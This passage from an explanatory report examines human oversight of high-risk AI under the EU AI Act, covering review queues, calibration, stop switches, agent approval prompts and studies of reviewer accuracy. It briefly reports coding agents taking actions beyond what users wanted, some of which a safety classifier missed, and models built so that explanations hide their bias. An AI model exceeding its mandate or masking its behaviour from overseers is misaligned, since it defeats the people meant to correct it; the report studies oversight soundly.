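There is a good case that explanations can serve the law's purpose without being fully faithful. The Act does not require a complete account of the computation, and the Court of Justice has held that such an account would not satisfy the GDPR. An applicant who learns that the system counted three years of experience can see that it missed a job, whether the attribution was +14 or +9. A developer who sees a large attribution for postcode has reason to investigate, even if another method would have ranked postcode third. The alternative may be no explanation, or a recruiter's recollection, which can also be inaccurate.

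This argument works best if the errors are accidental. However, the provider chooses the method, the baseline and the test, and the employer may later have to defend the decision against a discrimination claim. Pathak cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built biased models for which SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations. Shanklin and colleagues point to research arguing that the ambiguity of such explanations lets providers select ones that are hard to contest. Even an accidental error can do harm by sending a person to check the wrong record, as in the credit example.

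The weight of this objection depends on who receives the explanation. A provider's developers can run a second explanation method or alter the input. A rejected applicant can do neither, so explanations under Article 86 should meet a higher standard than those on a developer's dashboard. The provider can help by committing to its method, comparison group and tests before release, so that nobody can choose them to suit a particular complaint.

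The employer can also favour statements that others can verify, such as "with two more years of experience, your score would have been 79, above that month's cut-off of 78" (illustrative numbers). An authority with access to the system could check this by running the application again with that change, if the software company had kept the model version that produced the original score. No explanation of a single decision can show whether the system treats older applicants unfairly as a group.

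## Tools that let people review, override and stop a system

The person assigned to watch, interpret, override or stop a high-risk system (the overseer) needs controls as well as explanations. The official text of Article 14(4), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five abilities that a system must give its overseers "as appropriate and proportionate", and software can support each of them.

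| Overseers must be able to | Software functions | In the ranking system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Notes on known limits, dashboards, alerts on drift or unusual inputs | A warning that the training data contained few foreign qualifications |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Hiding the output at first; planted errors in training exercises | The recruiter grades the application before seeing the score of 71 |
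| (c) Interpret outputs correctly | Feature attributions, counterfactuals, confidence scores | A comparison with applicants who narrowly made the shortlist |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Review queues, override and undo controls | The recruiter moves a low-ranked applicant onto the shortlist |
| (e) Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Stop button and a fallback procedure | Scoring stops and applications appear in order of arrival |

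Article 14(3) lets the provider leave oversight measures to the deployer, so a company could sell the ranking system without a review queue and instruct employers to check a sample of applications themselves. Human checks do not take a system out of the high-risk class because they do not change its purpose or area of use, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

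For high-risk uses, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends "human in the loop" oversight, where a person validates each action before it takes effect, over "human on the loop" oversight, where a person can only step in afterwards. It does so even at high volume. If an organisation received 10,000 applications a month, for example, reviewing them all at four minutes each would take about 667 hours. Article 14 of the Act does not require people to review every case beforehand, and much oversight software is designed to choose which cases they see.

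### Review queues

A review queue typically works as follows:

1. The system scores an application but holds back the result.
2. A rule determines whether the application needs review.
3. The software assigns it to a reviewer and displays the application, the score and any explanation.
4. The reviewer accepts the result, changes it or passes the case to a colleague.
5. The software releases the final result and records both the system's proposal and the reviewer's decision, as AESIA recommends.

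Amazon's documentation for Augmented AI, a cloud service for human review, describes two built-in triggers for its document and image analysis. One sends a case to a person when the model's confidence is below a threshold, and the other sends a set percentage of cases, chosen at random. For any other model, including one that ranks applicants, the customer's own program has to determine when a review starts. Label Studio, an open-source program mainly for labelling training data, can sort cases by prediction score and show a model's prediction as a draft for a person to correct. A provider that used it for live decisions would have to write code to hold back each result until the reviewer has finished.

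Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a case in time. The software can release the score automatically, which makes review optional in busy weeks, or hold the case indefinitely, which leaves applicants waiting. This setting may matter more than the screen layout, and a demonstration with three sample cases is unlikely to reveal it.

### Routing by confidence

The most common rule sends reviewers the cases the model is least certain about. Suppose the ranking system puts 500 of the 10,000 applications on the wrong side of the cut-off, and the employer reviews the 15% it is least certain about. All the numbers here are illustrative. At four minutes each, the 1,500 reviews take 100 hours a month. If the reviewed applications include 300 of the errors and reviewers catch 70% of those, they correct 210, or 42% of all errors.

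Better reviewers could raise this figure to 60% at most. Even if they caught every error they saw, the other 200 would remain, because the routing rule does not send those cases to reviewers.

How high it is depends on the confidence scores. These are well calibrated if the model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. In the example, one in five reviewed applications is an error, so their average confidence should be about 80%. The remaining 8,500 contain 200 errors, so theirs should be about 98%. The table shows what happens if the scores are wrong:

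| Confidence scores | Applications reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught at 70% | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well calibrated | 1,500 | 300 (60%) | 210 (42%) | 100 hours |
| Too high overall, with a fixed threshold | 800 | 190 (38%) | 133 (27%) | 53 hours |
| Too high for one group, with a fixed 15% reviewed | 1,500 | 250 (50%) | 175 (35%) | 100 hours |
| Unrelated to errors | 1,500 | 75 (15%) | About 53 (11%) | 100 hours |

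When a model is overconfident, fewer cases fall below the confidence threshold, so the review queue gets shorter. The employer sees the 47 hours of work saved but not the 77 additional errors that reach applicants.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident. They proposed temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted on separate data. For a yes-or-no decision, this changes the confidence values but not their order. It can therefore correct a review queue that takes cases below a fixed confidence threshold, but a queue that takes the least certain 15% will still select the same cases. It also cannot correct overconfidence about one group, such as applicants with foreign qualifications, because it adjusts everyone's confidence by the same rule. The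 provider has to measure calibration separately for each group, which requires enough cases from that group.

Calibration also cannot correct biased labels. If past recruiters consistently rejected good applicants over 55, a model trained on those decisions will reject similar applicants with high confidence, so the human review queue will leave them out.

The recruiters in the example read down from the top of the list, which is also a routing rule. They can remove weak applicants from the shortlist, but they never see a good applicant whom the system ranked 3,000th.

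Checking a random sample of the unreviewed applications gives some protection. Checking 300 of the 8,500 would take 20 hours and find about seven errors, if reviewers recognised them all. The 95% interval for all 8,500 would be roughly 50 to 350 errors, which is enough to show that the queue misses errors but gives only a rough estimate of how many.

### Learned deferral

Confidence routing ignores how good the reviewers are. A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for a recruiter, in which case the review costs four minutes and gains nothing. Learned deferral trains the system to estimate both. The ideal rule, if every mistake costs the same, is to send a case to a person when

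P(person is right | case) > P(model is right | case)

For example, if the model has a 75% chance of being right about an application and a recruiter has a 70% chance, the system lets the model decide, although a 90% confidence threshold would have sent the application to the review queue. If the model has a 92% chance and a recruiter who knows the trade has a 97% chance, the system sends the application to the recruiter.

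In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag trained a single classifier that can either answer a case or pass it to an expert, by adding "defer" to its possible answers. Mozannar and other researchers later published human_ai_deferral, an open-source library with several methods for learning when to defer.

The training data must contain the input, a person's decision and the correct answer for each case. Medical images can sometimes meet this condition, because a later biopsy establishes the diagnosis. Job applications rarely do, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The trained rule also reflects the people whose decisions it learned from. If two experienced recruiters leave, the system will keep sending their successors the cases that suited the old team. For the employer in the example, confidence routing with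 a random sample is probably the safer choice, because staff can at least check how well it works.

### Alerts on unusual inputs and drift

Alerts help overseers notice problems that no single case reveals. An unusual-input detector measures how far a new application lies from the training data and flags it if the distance exceeds a limit. If the provider sets the limit so that 1% of ordinary applications exceed it, the detector will flag about 100 a month even when nothing has changed. Alibi Detect, a companion to the Alibi explanation library, includes detectors of this kind and tests for drift.

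Drift detectors compare a recent batch of data with a reference data set, column by column. According to its documentation, Evidently by default reports drift in a whole data set once at least half of its columns have drifted. In a data set with 40 columns, 19 could drift without triggering that warning, although the results for each column would show it. A more sensitive setting causes false alarms. Testing each of the 40 columns every day at the usual 5% significance level will produce about two a day even if the stream of applications hasn't changed, and overseers will soon stop opening them.

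Drift in the inputs is also only indirect evidence of errors. A new advertising campaign may bring in younger applicants whom the model ranks well, or the job may change while the inputs stay the same, making the old ranking unsuitable. NannyML, another open-source library, instead estimates a model's current accuracy from its confidence scores, before the true outcomes are known. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, so an overconfident model can make both the review queue and the alert less reliable.

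An alert needs a named recipient and an agreed response, because otherwise the software only sends an email that nobody has to act on. In the example, if the scores of applicants from one region suddenly fell, the employer might have to pause automatic rejections for that region until someone had examined 50 cases.

### Override and reversal

Article 14(4)(d) names several actions that need different controls. To disregard a score, a recruiter only needs to be able to decide without it, so the software must not require a score before a case can move on. An override replaces the system's result with the recruiter's before it takes effect. A reversal undoes a result that has already taken effect, which is much harder. For example, the software cannot restore an applicant's chance at a job after the employer has sent a rejection and filled the post.

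A provider can make decisions reversible by delaying effects that are hard to undo. For instance, the software could hold rejection emails for five days, and an overseer who found a fault in that time could withdraw the whole batch.

Overrides also have to last. If the system rescores all applications every night, a recruiter's correction from Tuesday may disappear on Wednesday unless the software stores it separately from the score. Moving one applicant up a ranking also moves another down, so if a shortlist has 400 places, the software should either show the recruiter who drops to 401st or let the list grow by one.

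Small differences in effort can influence how often people use these controls. Many programs ask reviewers for a written reason when they override the system but not when they agree with it. These reasons help improve the system, but the extra minute it takes to write one makes agreeing easier than overriding. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of both overrides and agreements would collect similar information without making agreement easier.

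### Stop functions

Article 14(4)(e) requires a stopped system to halt in a "safe state" but does not define the term, so the provider has to. For the ranking system, it could mean that scoring stops, unsent rejections stay unsent, and recruiters see applications in order of arrival. For an insulin pump, stopping could itself endanger the patient. AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever the system's level of autonomy, and a continuity plan for the process that depended on it. Without such a plan, the employer would have 10,000 applications a month and no staff to read them, so its managers would have a strong reason not to stop the system.

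Developers often build stop functions from feature flags, which are remote settings that turn parts of a program on or off. Unleash, an open-source flag system, includes a flag type called "kill switch". Programs that use it keep a local copy of the settings and check for changes at intervals, by default every 15 seconds in its library for the JavaScript platform Node.js. If they lose contact with the Unleash server, they continue with the last settings they received. This keeps ordinary software running through a network fault, but a stop command may not arrive. A 15-second delay hardly matters for a ranking that recruiters read the next morning, but for a machine that moves, both the delay and continuing on old settings would be unacceptable.

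A hosted system needs separate stop switches for the software company and for each customer. The company may want to stop the model for all its customers, while an employer must be able to stop its own use without asking the company. Staff should also rehearse the procedure, because only a trial shows whether a switch works and who has permission to use it.

### The two-person check

Under Article 14(5), a deployer of remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement where they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, fields that include many of the most likely users.

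Software can enforce the procedure by sending the match to two different accounts, hiding each reviewer's answer from the other, and withholding the match from everyone who could act on it unless both reviewers confirm it. Recital 73 of the Act suggests that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

The value of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two people judge. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches (an illustrative figure) and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the second reviewer goes along with half of the first one's mistakes, both will confirm 5%. Hiding the first answer removes one cause of agreement, but both people still look at the same blurred photograph and may both be misled by two strangers who look alike. Requiring both reviewers to confirm a match also means that more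 true matches are rejected. If each reviewer rejects 10% of true matches, two independent reviewers will together confirm only 81% of them.

### Approval prompts for agents

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. A recruitment agent, for example, might open applications, search for missing details, write to applicants and book interviews. Review queues suit systems that produce one output per case, but an agent can do damage at any step, so its overseers need control over its actions.

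The usual control is an approval prompt, where the program pauses before an action, displays it and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, includes a component that pauses before chosen actions and lets a person approve, edit or reject them. Permission settings reduce the number of prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users can write rules that allow an action, require a prompt for it or forbid it, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it.

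Approving every action can take reviewers many hours. As an illustration, if the recruitment agent takes six actions per application, 10,000 applications a month produce 60,000 prompts. At 15 seconds each, answering them takes 250 hours. If the employer lets the agent read files freely and requires approval only for messages to applicants, which are one action in six, the work falls to about 42 hours. The employer then relies on having correctly decided in advance which actions need approval.

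Published data on how people answer such prompts come mainly from programming. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Someone who has approved the last 13 prompts may well give the 14th less thought, but a careful user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the proposed actions were harmless. The approval rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether users considered each prompt or approved out of habit.

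Many users stop answering approval prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. This is reasonable for a programmer who can restore an earlier version of the code. But AESIA advises against this arrangement, known as "human on the loop", for most high-risk uses because the effects on people may be hard to reverse.

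Developers have looked for ways to ask users for permission less often. One is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can act freely because it cannot reach anything outside. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Another is a second model that judges the agent's actions. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be half or nearly twice that. Such a filter may well do better than a tired person clicking "allow". But Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system, so a provider could count the filter as a safeguard but would still have to show what its human overseers can do.

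An overseer who approves an agent's steps one by one can also miss a problem that arises only when the steps are combined. For example, an agent might read applicants' dates of birth, compute a figure from them and sort a list by that figure. Each step looks harmless on its own, but together they rank people by age. The overseer is more likely to notice this if the software shows the whole plan before the work begins and a summary of completed actions afterwards.

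### The draft European standard

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 may eventually define many of these functions, and its title has changed more than once. In February 2026, ETUC still listed human oversight in Part 1 of the series, with logging and transparency. In March, the Serbian standards institute (ISS) registered a Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight" (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The drafters have since moved transparency to Part 2, so Part 3 now covers only human oversight.

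DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date of the draft and 7 October as the end of the German public enquiry. If Part 3 takes eleven months, as the quality management standard did, it would carry a presumption of conformity from about July 2027, five months before the Annex III rules apply. A failed enquiry or a slow review by the Commission would use up those five months.

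The draft's table of contents, also from DIN, sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. It lists separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and for moving to a safe state. Other clauses concern the time available to react, overloaded overseers, cases where real-time human intervention is not technically possible, and testing for automation bias. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical means to prevent unreviewed matches from being used and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other.

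Its main audience is organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It therefore sets requirements for the ranking system an employer buys, including a clause on how the provider should specify measures for deployers, but probably says less about how the employer should run its own review team. ISO/IEC 42105, a separate international document, offers general guidance on human oversight. It was at the final ballot stage in February, according to ETUC, and gives no presumption of conformity.

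### What the interface cannot supply

Under Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, overseers must have competence, training and authority, as well as "the necessary support" from the deployer. A software company cannot sell any of these with its interface.

Time is the easiest to calculate. At 4 minutes each, the 1,500 reviews in the example take 100 hours a month. If the employer assigns one person for 80 hours, the average review shrinks to 3.2 minutes, but the software will still record every case as reviewed. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that requirements might have to cover working conditions, such as the maximum length of an oversight shift, as well as the overseer's skills.

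A person's authority to override or stop a system depends on what happens when they use the control. A recruiter may have an override button but also a manager who questions every use of it, or an hourly target for processing applications that leaves no time to disagree with the system. A stop button has the same problem on a larger scale, because pressing it halts hiring for the whole company.

Overseers also need training and competence that an interface cannot provide. A recruiter can complete a course on automation bias and still know too little about warehouse work to recognise a good applicant with an unusual career. Langer and colleagues note that overseers in hiring may also need training in ethical reasoning. AESIA recommends assessing what staff have learned, and proposes a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether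 staff notice. It restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could harm someone. Staff who know they are being tested may pay more attention than they usually would.

Companies may treat the controls themselves as proof that oversight works. Langer and colleagues warn that an auditor could confirm that a stop button or a training course exists without learning whether the oversight is effective. Developers may encourage this. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at a start-up with about ten development staff, where the team prioritised duties that helped users or their own work and regarded those meant for verification as box-ticking.

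Under Article 26(3), the deployer is free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so the software company cannot decide how many recruiters the employer assigns. But the employer must follow the instructions for use, and the company can state there that the queue is designed for reviewers who know the job and spend four minutes on each case.

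## How human oversight is tested

An auditor can test human oversight by checking that the required measures exist, or by measuring whether the people who use them catch errors. The two methods can give very different results.

### Checklists and measurements

A checklist turns Article 14 into statements that an auditor can confirm. Langer and colleagues suggest items such as "there is a stop button" and a statement that the overseer's training covers the system's capacities and limitations. Punzi and colleagues drew up similar questions for recruitment systems about who is responsible for oversight, whether overseers can recognise the risks, and which anomalies must be reported to them. An employer could answer all of these truthfully without anyone having watched a recruiter review an application.

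Langer and colleagues see two problems with checklists. The list has no natural end, and nobody knows how often an auditor should repeat it.

Another way to test human oversight is to observe overseers at work for a set period and record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. This provides evidence of how effective the oversight is, but it requires people trained in psychology or user research, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether a company must repeat the study after every model update or change of staff.

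Checklists and studies share some difficulties. No system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once, so testers may disagree about which outputs are wrong. Neither method directly observes an overseer's awareness of automation bias, because it is a mental state. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any oversight arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that it was the best available.

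They propose combining the methods, for instance by running a study when a checklist gives no clear result. But a completed checklist gives a clear result, which may be wrong. It would be better to decide whether to run a study based on how much harm an undetected error could do.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives testers a way to score reviewers. A hit is a wrong output that the reviewer catches, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, testers calculate two numbers:

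Sensitivity: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and is zero if the reviewer rejects both equally often. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer wants before rejecting an output. A positive value means the reviewer tends to accept outputs.

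Suppose recruiters catch 70% of wrong scores and reject 20% of correct ones. These rates convert to z-scores of 0.524 and −0.842. Sensitivity is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37, and the criterion is −½ × (0.524 − 0.842), or about 0.16. The recruiters have moderate skill and lean slightly towards accepting scores.

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the standard error of the detection rate is the square root of 0.70 × 0.30 / 100, or about 0.046. The 95% interval is about nine points either way, from 61% to 79%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 320 planted errors. The uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers make all the decisions, because one careless reviewer can lower the overall rate.

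Single reviewers are harder to score because someone shown ten errors may catch all of them, and Φ⁻¹ of 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to tests of people checking AI-assisted work, recommends adding half a case to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

The same paper gives a formula for the best threshold:

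β* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(value of accepting a correct output + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The reviewer should reject an output if the evidence is more than β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. Over-reliance then means accepting outputs more readily than the stakes justify. The formula also implies that reviewers should reject less readily when errors are rare, so a test with many more errors than the real queue may produce a higher hit rate than reviewers reach in daily work.

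### Why an override rate proves little

In the routing example, recruiters review 1,500 applications a month, of which 300 have wrong outputs. The table compares four kinds of reviewer, assuming that every rejection of a correct output produces a wrong result (all numbers are illustrative):

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate | Wrong results after review |
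| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 300 |
| 70% hits, 20% false alarms | 210 | 240 | 30% | 330 |
| Same sensitivity, criterion of 1.01 | 111 | 54 | 11% | 243 |
| Rejects 30% at random | 90 | 360 | 30% | 570 |

The skilled reviewer and the random one have the same override rate. The skilled reviewer also leaves more wrong results than someone who approves everything, because correct outputs are four times as common as wrong ones, and overriding correct outputs adds more errors than catching wrong ones removes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is about 1.01, and a reviewer who uses it overrides least often of the three who override at all.

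The comparison changes if missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct output. In hiring, for example, wrongly excluding a good applicant may matter more than giving a recruiter one more weak application to read. The reviewer who catches 70% of errors does better than one who approves everything once missing an error is about 1.14 times as bad as rejecting a correct output. Somebody therefore has to decide how serious each mistake is before anyone can judge whether the review is worthwhile.

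How often reviewers change an AI system's outputs can reveal little about how well they check them. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who were checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos by planting errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings (a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.13). But they revised 21% of the wrong ratings and 17% of the correct ones, so their revisions hardly distinguished between the two. An auditor who saw only the overall revision rate of about 18% might still conclude that the experts were checking attentively.

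*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. It recommends considering the rate alongside the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, reading individual cases closely, and checking that reviewers are free to decide.

#### Measures of appropriate reliance

Reliance measures record what happens when a person and the system disagree. The reviewer first decides alone, then sees the system's output and makes a final decision. The tester calculates two rates:

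- Of the cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the system was right, how often did the reviewer switch?
- Of the cases where the reviewer was right at first and the system was wrong, how often did the reviewer hold firm?

A hypothetical recruiter might switch to the system's answer in 24 of 40 cases of the first kind (60%) and keep their own answer in 15 of 20 cases of the second kind (75%). Someone who always follows the system would score 100% and 0%, so neither rate is useful without the other.

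Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the score can itself improve the result, because it makes them think about the case. If the real interface shows the score immediately, the test will probably make oversight look better than it is.

### Experiments in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment directly relevant to the running example, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals and showed each of them 12 pairs of these people as applicants. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay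 depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

Gaudeul and colleagues compared three groups of professionals. One group decided without AI recommendations. The second saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told both AI groups how their system treated gender and nationality, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

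The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices in all three groups. The warning apparently did not protect them, which suggests that an on-screen notice may not be enough to satisfy Article 14(4)(b).

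However, the professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible, since advice that people often ignore can still shift their choices on average.

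*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals would have hired better performers on average if they had followed the AI's recommendations. Those with the generic AI hired people who solved an average of 59.9 sums, compared with 64.8 if they had followed its recommendations. With the fair AI, the figures were 59.9 and 61.2. Professionals without AI did no better than choosing at random.

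These results may not apply fully to real recruiters. The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic AI also had, so they could not contribute knowledge it lacked. The researchers also trained and tested the systems on the same 528 people, which may exaggerate how good the recommendations were.

#### A field study with a better result

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter sees 100 AI-recommended candidates but can skip them, and can also search the CV database. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It divides the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a result of 1 means parity.

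| How candidates were chosen | Ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Top AI recommendations, without a recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, candidates from a later search | 0.876 |

Recruiters made the AI's list of candidates more balanced, and the group they found afterwards was even more balanced. Unlike the professionals in the Commission's experiment, these recruiters could look beyond the system's suggestions. The software also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender.

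The study cannot show that looking at the recommendations caused the improvement from 0.813 to 0.854, because recruiters chose when to use the AI, partly based on the job's difficulty and sector. The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, but its averages differ by 0.041. A more balanced list is not necessarily more accurate, and the study could not check accuracy because Jobindex does not know which candidates employers hired.

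The employer in the example could copy one feature of this arrangement by letting recruiters search all 10,000 applications instead of only reading down the ranking. The employer would have to test whether this helps its own applicants.

### Experiments on face recognition and in public administration

When a system improves, the errors it still makes may be harder for people to notice. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition...*. They took pairs of similar-looking strangers that four commercial algorithms would wrongly match, and sorted the pairs by the strictest setting at which the algorithms still matched them. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine such pairs and three true matches.

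Between errors from the least strict range and those from the strictest, sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24, and the share of false matches that volunteers accepted rose from 8.5% to 21%. At the strictest range, sensitivity varied between algorithms from 1.06 to 1.44, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who compares only accuracy could therefore choose a system whose mistakes the buyer's staff are unlikely to notice.

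The volunteers rejected 33% of true matches. If two of them judged independently under the two-person rule of Article 14(5), both would confirm about 4% of the false matches from the strictest range, but only about 45% of the true ones. Edakoth and colleagues chose hard pairs, so people should do better on ordinary cases. But the volunteers had no time limit, looked at good photographs and did not know the algorithm's decision. Three quarters of their pairs were false matches, which may have made them more suspicious than an officer who rarely sees one.

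Evidence from public authorities is mostly older. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that London police officers using live face recognition judged three times as many of its matches correct as actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode risk assessment software, but mainly to detain people it recommended releasing. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. By contrast, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

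### Whether explanations help reviewers

Green also reviewed experiments which found that explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and that some led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In one experiment this happened even though the explanations had no connection with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. All of this research predates 2022, so it does not cover the written reasons that current language models produce.

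The Commission's experiment does not separate the effect of the AI recommendations from that of the explanations, because everyone who saw the recommendations also saw LIME weights for each input.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses language models as overseers to separate two effects an explanation can have on an overseer's judgement. A convincing explanation may make errors harder to recognise, which lowers sensitivity. A longer explanation may also give the overseer more to doubt, which shifts the criterion towards rejection and increases false alarms.

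A provider can distinguish these effects by showing feature attributions to only half of its test reviewers. As an illustration, suppose reviewers without attributions have 70% hits and 20% false alarms, and reviewers with them have 60% and 13%. Sensitivity is almost unchanged at 1.38, while the criterion rises from 0.16 to 0.44. The attributions have made reviewers more willing to accept outputs, with almost no effect on their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. If hits had fallen to 60% while false alarms stayed at 20%, sensitivity would have dropped to 1.09, and the provider should consider removing the attributions from the screen. This can happen even when explanations are faithful, because faithfulness is about how accurately an explanation reflects the model, not how it affects reviewers.

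### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. As a result, Green argues, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable.

The argument is that when an authority wants to use an algorithm that may be inaccurate or biased, the law permits it on condition that a person can override the result. This reassures lawmakers and the public, but the person catches few of the errors and may add new ones. When something goes wrong, the authority and the vendor blame that person, who chose neither the system nor the workload. For example, after a false face recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the chief had also admitted that the system was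 wrong 96% of the time.

Green is also sceptical of policies that call for overseers to disagree with a system regularly. He argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides before anyone will trust it, the authority should improve it or stop using it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* contains a related contradiction. The court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing, but upheld the sentence because it would have been the same without the score. This leaves the score with no purpose, since it is not allowed to change any decision.

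Green would keep people involved but require authorities to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all, show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and obtain public approval before using it. Some uses, such as face recognition by police, would remain unacceptable however well the overseers performed.

### The reply that oversight works under conditions

Other researchers accept much of this evidence but ask what the failed arrangements lacked. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

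- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the system, the situation and the effects of intervening.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can act deliberately, which exhaustion or distraction may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

In the example, a recruiter who cannot reopen a rejected application lacks causal power. One who sees only a score lacks epistemic access, and one whose bonus depends on speed may lack fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that interfaces can support fitting intentions by making the work motivating, though they cannot stop someone with bad intentions. The conditions seem to affect one another. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful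 choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash that followed. The experiment measured how participants felt about their responsibility, not how many errors they caught.

There is also a legal reply. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions depends on whether a person took part, while Article 14 requires effective oversight. Many of the policies Green examined resemble the GDPR's rule, and a person who approves everything can satisfy them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as reducing the frequency and severity of harm, including harm the overseers cause. By that standard, the reviewer who turned 300 wrong results into 330 would fail unless the resulting errors were less serious.

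The reply shows that bad results in some workplaces do not mean oversight fails everywhere, but not that an ordinary employer can meet the four conditions with four minutes per application. Green answers that checking a prediction may be harder than making one, especially if the organisation bought the system because it predicts better than its staff. The face recognition results support this, since reviewers did worst on the errors that remained under the strictest settings. The disagreement is therefore largely about evidence, and both sides' arguments support testing the people and the system together before use.

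### Who must counter automation bias

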